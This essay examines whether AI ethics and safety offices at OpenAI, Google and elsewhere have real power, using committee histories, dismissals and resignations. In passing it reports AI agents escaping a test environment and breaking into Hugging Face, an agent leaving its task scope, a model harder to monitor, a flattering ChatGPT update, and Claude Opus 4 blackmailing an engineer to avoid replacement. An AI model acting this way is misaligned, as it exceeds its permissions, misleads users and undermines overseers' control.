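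An AI ethics office could meet the same conditions. Nobody knows in advance how people will use a new model, whom it will harm or how regulators will judge it, so an office that shapes decisions about design and release is coping with uncertainty. The office is hard to replace if its staff understand both ethics and the technology and can work well with engineers who want to be first to market. To become central, it might act as an independent watchdog, place its staff in product teams or train everyone else.

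But a broken machine stops production at once, while a harmful product may sell well for years. Biddle and colleagues think an ethics office becomes necessary to a company only under pressure from customers and campaigners, from governments, or from people the company needs to keep, such as major investors and engineers with scarce skills. All of these pressures are hard to sustain. Campaign groups run short of money, politicians may depend on technology firms for donations, and executives who care about ethics also have other priorities. The office's power depends mostly on these pressures, so it can shrink even if the office's formal position stays the same.

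Centrality is also tricky to use as evidence. Technology firms have closed several ethics offices without much disruption, and Biddle and colleagues conclude that those offices were not central. This is fair evidence that the offices had little power but poor evidence that they were useless, since a factory that closed its fire brigade would make just as many goods the next day. An office can also look central without restraining anybody, because if every launch needs its signature, launches would stop without it even if it signs everything.

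### The investigator's questions

Biddle and colleagues propose three groups of questions for journalists, auditors, regulators and anyone else who wants to investigate an ethics office.

| Group | What the answers help to establish | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a genuine ethics office? | Whether the office works with other units, including research and development, to apply stated values | Does it issue specific requirements, such as ruling out a data source or a use? Did the company write its values for its own situation, or are they generic? Can staff report problems to it in confidence? |
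| Does it have power? | Whether other units change what they do | Which projects need its approval, and when? Has it ever refused? Do other units obey it? What would go wrong without it? |
| What can it monitor, and who monitors it? | Whether it is too small for the job, or serves the wrong people | What is its budget? How many full-time staff does it have compared with research and development? Who can dismiss its members? May current and former employees criticise the company? |

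The most useful question is probably whether the office has ever refused a project, because a company loses nothing by granting a right of refusal that nobody uses. But an office with few refusals may still have a lot of influence, since engineers who know it is strict may fix problems before they apply. An investigator should therefore also ask which projects were changed or dropped before they reached a formal decision.

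Many companies will not say whether their ethics office can change a decision. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics office takes on a duty to answer serious questions about it in good faith. If it can't or won't, outsiders have good reason to think that the office is symbolic, though they may be wrong. This reasoning does not apply to a company that never advertised its ethics, and outsiders may have to admit that they don't know whether that company's office is symbolic.

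How much they can infer from silence depends on how often serious companies also stay silent. Suppose that 60 per cent of companies with effective offices would answer a detailed letter, and 30 per cent of companies with symbolic ones would. An assessor who started with even odds and got no reply should put the chance of a symbolic office at

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.4) = 0.64.

This is a modest change from 50 per cent. A company facing a lawsuit has reason to keep quiet whatever its office does. A company with a symbolic office and a good press team can also write an impressive reply, so answers are stronger evidence when they name decisions that others can check.

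### When a powerful office is not enough

A company can be ethics-washing even when its ethics or safety office has the power to change decisions, sometimes because the office is too small to deliver everything the company advertises. Biddle and colleagues imagine one office that reviews early research projects properly but can't follow products after launch, and another that makes systems easier to explain but never gets to the company's other promises.

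Some offices apply their rules only when it is convenient, and skip a required review when a deadline is close. The people who skip it may believe that the product is safe. Outsiders can easily miss the skipped reviews because the company can point to many genuine ones. They can learn more by examining the few releases for which a review would have been expensive than by calculating how often reviews took place.

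The most worrying case is an office that wrongdoers have co-opted. Biddle and colleagues give the example of an office that ensures research subjects have given informed consent, but also covers up misconduct that would seriously harm the company if exposed. Meta's leaked chatbot rules may belong here, since its chief ethicist reportedly approved the passages on romantic conversations with children. Someone who checked only whether Meta had consulted its ethicist would have been reassured.

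One objection is that the test is too demanding. Even an office with no power might put up posters about social responsibility that lead a researcher to think of a risk she would otherwise have missed. Biddle and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that a powerless office proves only that the office itself is for show, not that the company is ethics-washing.

An ethics office has some power by Dahl's definition if its posters lead a researcher to do something she would not otherwise have done. By Hickson's conditions, the same office has none if nobody would miss it. The two definitions give different answers for offices that can persuade people but not give them orders. It seems better to treat power as a matter of degree and compare the office's effect with what the company claims for it. Posters would not fulfil a promise to hold back unsafe products, though they might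 be enough if the company only promised to raise awareness.

### How prosecutors recognise a paper programme

American prosecutors face much the same problem. They may treat a company that has broken the law more leniently if it had a serious compliance programme, which gives companies in trouble an incentive to claim they had one. Prosecutors use the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, first published in 2017 and revised in September 2024, to assess whether a programme is well designed, has the resources and authority to work, and works in practice. The department calls a programme that exists only in documents a "paper program".

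Many of the prosecutors' questions match those of Biddle and colleagues. Prosecutors ask how compliance staff compare with other departments in rank, pay and access to decision-makers, whether they can reach the board directly, and how often they leave. They also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected. The 2024 revision added a comparison between the technology a company uses to find business and the technology it uses to find risks, which would apply well to AI developers.

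Prosecutors can obtain internal records, and a company that misleads them has a lot to lose. Prosecutors also look at the programme as it was at the time of the offence, because a company under investigation will improve it. An ordinary assessor has neither the records nor the leverage. But prosecutors are concerned with the law, and an AI developer can obey every law while ignoring its own principles.

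An integrated ethics programme affects ordinary decisions, as when a manager's appraisal takes ethics into account. A code of conduct that nobody has to consult is easy to decouple from those decisions. *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), by Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran, used a survey of large American companies and found that outside pressure encouraged easily decoupled practices, while commitment among top managers encouraged both these and integrated ones.

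The survey's finding fits poorly with the idea that outside pressure gives ethics offices their power. Campaigners can see whether a company has an ethics office but not whether anyone loses a bonus for ignoring it, so the company can satisfy them just by having one. The survey is old and relied on companies' reports about themselves, and a practice that companies could easily keep separate from their decisions may still be influencing them. Still, the finding gives regulators a reason to require companies to give an ethics office particular powers as well as to set one up.

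### Google's council and OpenAI's committee

Google's 2019 advisory council fails almost every part of the test. Its unpaid members could only give advice. Google promised that the council would consider some of its most complex challenges, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but the council had no part in any decision that a project depended on.

Critics inside and outside Google had power over the company, and their protests ended the council after nine days. They changed a decision by Google's leadership, which the council never did. The theory would predict this, because Google could replace its unpaid advisers much more easily than its engineers.

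OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee started out nearly as weak. When it was set up in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). That September the company made it an independent board committee without Altman. OpenAI stated that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major models, and that it could, "along with the full board", delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

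The committee's formal powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who regard the reorganisation as a loss for the public, has checked each one. The committee now belongs to the Foundation's board and can require safeguards or halt a release. It is also supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On such matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

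OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security, so outsiders know only the outline of the committee's powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, interprets those powers broadly. He said in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" but about the whole range of safety and security problems in widely used AI systems.

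The committee's membership is not entirely clear either. In September 2024 OpenAI named three members besides Kolter, who were Adam D'Angelo (who runs Quora), Paul Nakasone (a retired general) and Nicole Seligman (formerly Sony's general counsel). The committee still had four members in November 2025. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join, with Kolter as chair, but did not name the other members.

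Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Before Christiano joined, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second such director, whom the agreements required by late October 2026.

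The best evidence that the committee has changed anything comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also held up a model, and that nobody had pushed back. Even Not For Private Gain, which has little reason to flatter OpenAI, accepts this as evidence that the committee can use its power to halt releases.

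| | Google's council (2019) | OpenAI's committee (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Outside the company | Part of the board of the non-profit that controls the company |
| Formal authority | Could give advice that developers were free to ignore | Can require safeguards and halt releases |
| Copes with uncertainty | No sign that it did | Reviews safety tests before major releases |
| Hard to replace | Google managed without it | Agreements with two states require it |
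| Central to the work | Four meetings a year | Can hold up a release, but its influence on earlier testing is unclear |
| Known effect on decisions | None | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays while it waited for information |

Kolter was under oath, and Google's council could never have imposed a delay. By the standard of Biddle and colleagues, OpenAI's committee is therefore not symbolic. But outsiders don't know when it asked for the delays or why. Waiting a few days for a missing report would be much weaker evidence of authority than waiting a month while a competitor launches its own model. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything expensive.

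On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cyber capability that the company classes as critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) covers seven points about the launch, including an admission that the new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but it doesn't mention the company's safety committee. Readers therefore can't tell whether the committee approved the release, asked for changes or had doubts.

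Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Somebody at OpenAI can evidently stop a release. If the committee made the decision, this would be much stronger evidence of its power than the two delays, but if managers withdrew the model before the committee reviewed it, the decision counts in the managers' favour and is no evidence about the committee.

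A committee that controls releases may also have little say over what happens before them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. On 27 June staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. It is not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

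OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation. The company has also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. This change is sensible because a model can evidently do harm before anyone proposes to release it.

The committee may also be an example of an office with power but too few resources. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. The agreements do oblige OpenAI to supply the people the Foundation reasonably needs. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the committee has no staff, it has to rely on information from the people it oversees.

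Those people also change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they appealed to the committee, among other bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

These examples don't show how OpenAI and Google compare today. Google's council dates from seven years ago, and the people who review Google DeepMind's current models might do better or worse on the same questions. Outsiders know about OpenAI's two delays mainly because Kolter testified in a lawsuit, and other companies may have had similar delays that never became public.

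### What people inside the companies report

Ethics staff can find their formal powers weaker in practice than on paper. The interviews that Ali and colleagues published in 2023 predate all the frontier safety policies, but they help to explain why ethics staff lost arguments even when their colleagues were friendly. The companies organised their work around product launches, so ethics work that did not help a launch was hard to prioritise. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and nobody could easily measure a harm that had not happened.

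Frequent reorganisations made things worse, because ethics staff relied on personal relationships to learn what other teams were doing. Individuals had to press their concerns themselves, at personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised groups. In Hickson's terms, these offices were not central. They had influence while somebody was willing to listen, and lost it when that person changed teams.

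Software engineers, who are usually harder to replace, reported similar trouble in *It's about Power* (2023), by David Gray Widder and colleagues. The researchers surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, many of them outside the large technology companies. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often could not get their ethical concerns resolved, because of their employers' incentives or because they could not risk their jobs. Being hard to replace evidently did not give them enough power on its own, which counts against a simple reading of the theory.

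Kolter's testimony is more recent and more encouraging, but he spoke as a committee chair, who sees what happens to the committee's own requests. A junior reviewer may know about concerns that a manager settled or ignored before they reached the committee. An assessor would need to hear from both to find out how much influence OpenAI's safety staff have.

### Ethics-washing and ethics suppression

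An office can also lose power it once had. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where a company still has formal ethical oversight but the oversight has little practical effect on decisions. This can happen without anyone being censored or openly rejecting ethics. He thinks competition is a major cause. Companies in a hurry leave less time for review, and ethics staff may be able to advise but not to escalate a dispute. Responsibility gets divided among engineers, lawyers, policy staff and product managers, so it becomes unclear who could stop a launch.

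Frimpong distinguishes this from ethics-washing, which he thinks depends on whether the commitment is authentic. A company could be sincere about ethics and still suppress it. The distinction holds if ethics-washing depends on intention. On the behavioural account, though, a company that keeps advertising an ethics office after the office has lost its influence is ethics-washing, whatever caused the loss.

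If an ethics or safety office stopped a product three years ago, it had power then but may have lost it since, so an assessor also needs a recent example, preferably from a time when a competitor was about to release something.

Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using their policies and public statements, along with journalism and academic work about them. He coded this material for formal ethics structures, their authority, competitive pressure, the ability to escalate a concern, and the outcome. He concluded that ethics structures at all four companies were more visible than powerful and lacked the authority to change strategic decisions much when pressure was high.

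The evidence is too thin for a conclusion this broad. Frimpong acknowledges that he had no interviews or internal records and did all the coding himself. He also chose companies that had already had public disputes about governance. All of them faced strong competition, so the study has no company under less pressure for comparison and can't show that competition weakened anyone's oversight. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI but still treated it as a sign that mature oversight can weaken, even though one would also expect little visible conflict if the office worked well.

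Public documents are poor evidence of whether an ethics or safety office can change a decision. Journalists report when a safety researcher resigns, but they seldom hear about a product team that fixes a problem after a reviewer objects. Kolter described the two delays at a trial about something else, roughly a month before Frimpong submitted his paper. A researcher who relied on OpenAI's announcements and earlier press coverage would probably have missed them.

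## How companies treat staff who bring unwelcome findings

When a company falls out with someone who raised a concern, the dispute often becomes public, and an assessor can learn a lot from it. A company with a sincere ethics programme and one that runs its programme for reputation will both publish results suggesting that a product is safe or a fault is cheap to fix. They have reason to act differently only when someone finds something that could cost them money.

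For each unwelcome finding, an assessor should record whether the company published it, whether the company changed the product or how it was made, and what happened to the person who found it. A company may fix a fault but withhold the paper, or publish the paper but leave the product alone and dismiss the author. The assessor should also note when any change was made, because a change made before any journalist has asked about the problem is better evidence of sincerity than one made afterwards.

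It also helps to separate findings, such as tumours in laboratory dogs, from opinions, such as the view that the whole industry is moving too fast. A researcher who resigns over that view may well be right, but the company hasn't suppressed anything by disagreeing.

### Wilhelm Hueper and the dye workers

Doctors had linked dye work with bladder cancer since 1895, when the German surgeon Ludwig Rehn described tumours in men who made a magenta dye. In 1921 the International Labour Office singled out two chemicals, benzidine and beta-naphthylamine. DuPont had started making dyes only a few years earlier, after the First World War cut off German supplies to the United States. Bladder cancers from dye work usually take a decade or more to appear.

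In the early 1930s, the pathologist Wilhelm Hueper worked at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory that Irénée du Pont, a former president of DuPont, helped to fund. When Hueper learned what DuPont made at its Chambers Works in New Jersey, he warned the company to expect bladder cancer among its workers. By his account, DuPont first replied that it had no cases, and some months later that it had found 23.

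DuPont then did much of what a sincere company would do. Its doctors examined workers' bladders and reported cases in medical journals. It hired Hueper in 1934 and the next year opened the Haskell Laboratory of Industrial Toxicology, one of the first such laboratories at an American company. Other researchers had given beta-naphthylamine to rats, mice and rabbits but had mostly failed to produce bladder tumours. Hueper gave it to dogs for much longer, and most developed tumours. He and two colleagues published the result in 1938.

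Hueper recalled that he asked to see where men handled beta-naphthylamine and benzidine, and that managers showed him a remarkably clean beta-naphthylamine building. A foreman told him that the staff had spent the night cleaning it for his visit. Hueper insisted on seeing the benzidine building and found powder everywhere. He complained to Irénée du Pont, got no answer, and never got into the plant again. DuPont dismissed him in 1937.

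The laboratory was therefore real and made a real discovery. But Hueper, a pathologist, couldn't enter the plant, so although he could show that beta-naphthylamine was dangerous, he couldn't find out how much of it workers breathed in or got on their skin. DuPont tried to reduce exposure but went on making the chemical until 1955, six years after the British company ICI had stopped. Several hundred people who worked at Chambers Works eventually developed bladder cancer. Many of them had handled the chemicals before the dog experiment, so an earlier end to production would not have saved them all.

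The story of the visit comes from an autobiography Hueper wrote in old age and never published, and he had a grievance. He dedicated his 1942 textbook on occupational tumours to workers who had died while making "better things" for others, alluding to DuPont's advertising slogan. But the dog experiment and the date when production ended matter more than the state of the floor, and neither depends on his memory.

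DuPont's scientists continued to find hazards. In 1961 they reported that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1981 the company learned that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. The US Environmental Protection Agency later accused DuPont of failing to report this, and in 2005 the company agreed to a settlement worth $16.5 million without admitting liability. A company can evidently run a competent laboratory for decades and still control who learns the results.

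### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 they and several others, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. They argued that training the models used a lot of energy, that nobody could properly check the huge quantities of training text, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

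Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and how, and offered to agree on a leaving date if it refused. She also sent an angry email to a group of colleagues about how Google treated women and minorities. In December 2020 the company cut off her access and said it was accepting her resignation. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

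Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said that the team had submitted the paper only a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Those would be ordinary reasons to send a paper back, but Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive disclosures, not for how well they covered the literature. Reuters reported the same month that Google had begun an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" and had told some authors to adopt a positive tone.

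Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she had used a program to search her work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had copied confidential business documents and other employees' private data from its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts can be true. A company has good reason to forbid staff from copying private files in bulk, and an employee who thinks her manager is covering something up has few other ways to prove it.

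The paper came out in March 2021, so Google barely delayed the criticism, and it drew far more readers to it. There is fairly good evidence that Google reviewed this paper more harshly than others. The evidence that it got rid of Gebru because of the paper is weaker, since an ultimatum and an angry email might have ended the relationship anyway.

These events are more than five years old, and different people now run Google's AI research. More recently, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that current and former Google DeepMind researchers found it harder to publish, particularly when a paper might make the company's Gemini models look worse than a competitor's. Google DeepMind denied blocking papers about security flaws, though outsiders cannot count the papers that researchers never submitted.

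### What OpenAI let leavers say

An assessor who relies on former employees needs to know whether they are free to speak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, shares in the company's profits that they had already earned and that might make up most of their wealth.

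Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, though he believed this would cost him equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His criticism is more believable than most because someone with a passing grudge would probably have signed.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so, and that the clause embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained this power and had his signature on them. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company. Companies often pay leavers for such a promise, but they much less often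 threaten to take back pay that people have already earned.

Even if OpenAI never enforced these terms, a leaver's silence or praise revealed very little about the company before May 2024, because happy and unhappy leavers had the same reason to keep quiet. Silence has been slightly more informative since then, but confidentiality agreements and the wish to work in the industry again still discourage former employees from speaking.

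In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn", asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk in public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of what they wanted to warn about. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the vagueness, but a general complaint is also safer than a specific one that the company could refute.

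The complaints about research are more specific. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish work on the risks of very advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on how ready it was for such AI, gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving in October 2024. He had helped write OpenAI's limits and accepted that a company needs some, but said they had become too much for him.

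OpenAI's economists made a similar complaint. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two had left, and that sources close to the team thought the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading developer it was also expected to build solutions. The company said it had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of the team's work.

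Kwon's position seems reasonable, though it would also be a convenient reason for not publishing bad news. Wired relied largely on unnamed people and did not identify a finished study that OpenAI had suppressed. The complaint still carries weight because three people in different jobs made it independently over about sixteen months, and one of them had helped write the rules.

### The resignations of February 2026

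Two resignations in the same week of February 2026 attracted a lot of attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI and several other crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, including within the organisation. According to TWiST Ticker, an investor's newsletter, he also had personal reasons and wanted to explore "questions that feel truly essential to me". Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

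Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that users had confided their medical fears and personal troubles to the chatbot, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit them, as Facebook had done. OpenAI said the advertisements would be clearly labelled and would not affect the chatbot's answers.

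Neither Hitzig nor Sharma accused an employer of hiding a result. Hitzig objected to a business decision that OpenAI had announced, and outsiders can check her prediction over time. Sharma's letter didn't mention any decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so it is hard to know what would confirm or refute it. Two co-founders of xAI left the same week, on apparently friendly terms, and one of them was excited about how fast AI was advancing. Tech Brew (2026) noted that turnover at large technology companies isn't abnormal.

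### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is more serious, because two of them had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI asked METR to investigate it independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, helped run a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

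The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later they published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and each posted a short account on social media.

| Researcher | Ground for dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
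|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, a reason OpenAI gave him only verbally | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation |
| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Too much contact with outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

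Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about changes that might make OpenAI's latest model harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such changes. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

OpenAI replied within hours that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. It added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

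In many retaliation cases in American courts, the employee first has to show that they did something the law protects, that the employer punished them, and that the facts suggest a connection between the two. The employer then has to give a legitimate reason for the punishment. The employee can still win by showing that this reason is a pretext, for example because colleagues who did what the employer objects to kept their jobs, or because the employer's explanation keeps changing.

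OpenAI dismissed the researchers about a month after METR's report, which somewhat supports their account. However, the company has cited sensitive information from the start, and that consistency supports its own. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who spoke to METR or had access to an executive's email, but outsiders know nothing about that. The researchers say their conduct had been normal a month earlier. If so, OpenAI either changed its rules without telling them or enforced the rules selectively, but only its own records could confirm this.

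OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence against the company, because details of a security investigation could help an attacker and employers rarely publish their case against a former employee. The researchers also have a stake in the dispute, since an accusation of mishandling secrets could damage their careers.

Even so, their letter contains some praise for OpenAI. They wrote that until the dismissals staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult outside experts, and that 394 employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development. Critics have no obvious reason to invent a compliment, so this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had tolerated internal dissent. They also warned that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which is compatible with the praise because three sudden dismissals could frighten staff who had previously felt safe.

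They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end METR's work, but this has not happened. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR among four outside organisations whose staff would assess the company's safety work from inside. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers complained that the programme gave outsiders much less access than Altman had promised. Their complaint about the promise is fair, but OpenAI would hardly have invited METR back if it were trying to get rid of an awkward investigator.

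### David Robinson and Jacob Coxon

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned the week the dismissals became public. On 3 October he argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's "culture is broken". In his view, the company releases products, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, which "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continued to improve its safety measures. TechCrunch did not report any connection between his resignation and the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

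Robinson is a good witness to how much time and care the safety reports got, because he led the work on them for years. He may also have been too close to that work to judge it well, and someone who has just resigned has reason to believe that staying was hopeless. His argument about trial and error doesn't depend on inside knowledge, and OpenAI has defended its method openly for years. It would help to know whether his managers ever took out something he wanted to include in a report.

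California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and also blamed its internal culture for the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before. OpenAI can contest these allegations, and Robinson's essay was already public when the lawyers filed them. Still, a lawsuit can force the company to produce internal messages about who raised a concern and what managers did next.

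Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He left Anthropic in September 2026 with a letter warning that AI could escape human control. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He was due to repeat the warning on 5 October at a New York City Council hearing, to which AI companies also sent representatives. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the council's speaker had invited him as part of an appeal to AI whistleblowers.

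A whistleblower usually reveals wrongdoing that an employer has hidden. Coxon warned mostly about the technology and the race to build it, and his employer had said similar things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon's resignation is therefore evidence that he was sincere, but it reveals little about how Anthropic handles unwelcome findings. It does raise the awkward question of why the company continues to build something that both he and Amodei consider so dangerous.

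### Departures are easier to see than retentions

Lists of public resignations leave out most cases that ended well, because employees rarely publicise a concern when their manager agreed with it and they stayed. Better-known companies such as OpenAI also get more coverage, so these lists partly reflect how interested journalists are in each company.

Suppose a company employs 200 people on safety and 24 of them leave in a year. Twenty of the 200 had brought unwelcome findings to their managers. If six of those 20 left, their departure rate was 30 per cent, against 10 per cent for the other 180. If only two left, it was 10 per cent, against about 12 per cent for the rest. Only the first pattern would be alarming, but newspapers could report 24 departures in either case. No AI developer publishes the figures needed to tell the two cases apart.

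A developer could let an outside auditor calculate these figures without naming anyone. It could also report how many concerns staff raised through formal channels and how many led to a change. Small numbers would make the result uncertain, and some people who raise concerns are dismissed for unrelated misconduct, so an auditor would also need to look at individual cases.

Since January 2026, California has barred large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. The law would probably not cover an economist who reports bad news about jobs, or a researcher who objects to advertising. A company that wanted to hear from them could extend the same protection to all its staff by contract.

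### Developers that published embarrassing findings

AI developers have also published unwelcome findings about their own products. This counts in their favour, but how much depends partly on whether the findings would have come out anyway. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and called in outside investigators. By its own account, though, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which could have made it public, so an insincere company in that position would also have disclosed it.

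The company's omissions are then more informative. In a letter from his office, Gregory Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that OpenAI had referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and outside reports but had not released the logs he asked for (Representative Casar's office, 2026). Richard Blumenthal, a senator from Connecticut, asked why OpenAI had not disclosed other incidents, after researchers suggested that it had known since June about agents hijacking a German website. He also asked why OpenAI had released Astra despite admitting that the model was harder to monitor, an unwelcome finding that the company had published itself (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Korbak, who had helped to look for the cause of that finding, lost his job within a month, though he does not say that this work was the reason.

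Findings that only the developer could have made are better evidence of sincerity. In March 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week trial with about 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial couldn't establish that heavy use had caused the loneliness, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No outsider could have worked out this figure, although OpenAI published it when a family was already suing the company over their son's suicide, and alongside claims that a new model handled such conversations better.

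OpenAI also admitted to overruling a warning from its own testers. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days, but only after users had complained. The company later wrote that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because the other tests and user ratings looked good. OpenAI did not have to mention the testers, and its disclosure gave outsiders a rare example of a concern that managers had overruled.

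Some of Anthropic's best-known findings are harder to interpret. In May 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test scenario, usually tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Critics saw this as advertising, because a model that can plot sounds powerful. The result also supported the company's case for regulation. But a company that cared only about sales might have preferred to keep the result from its customers.

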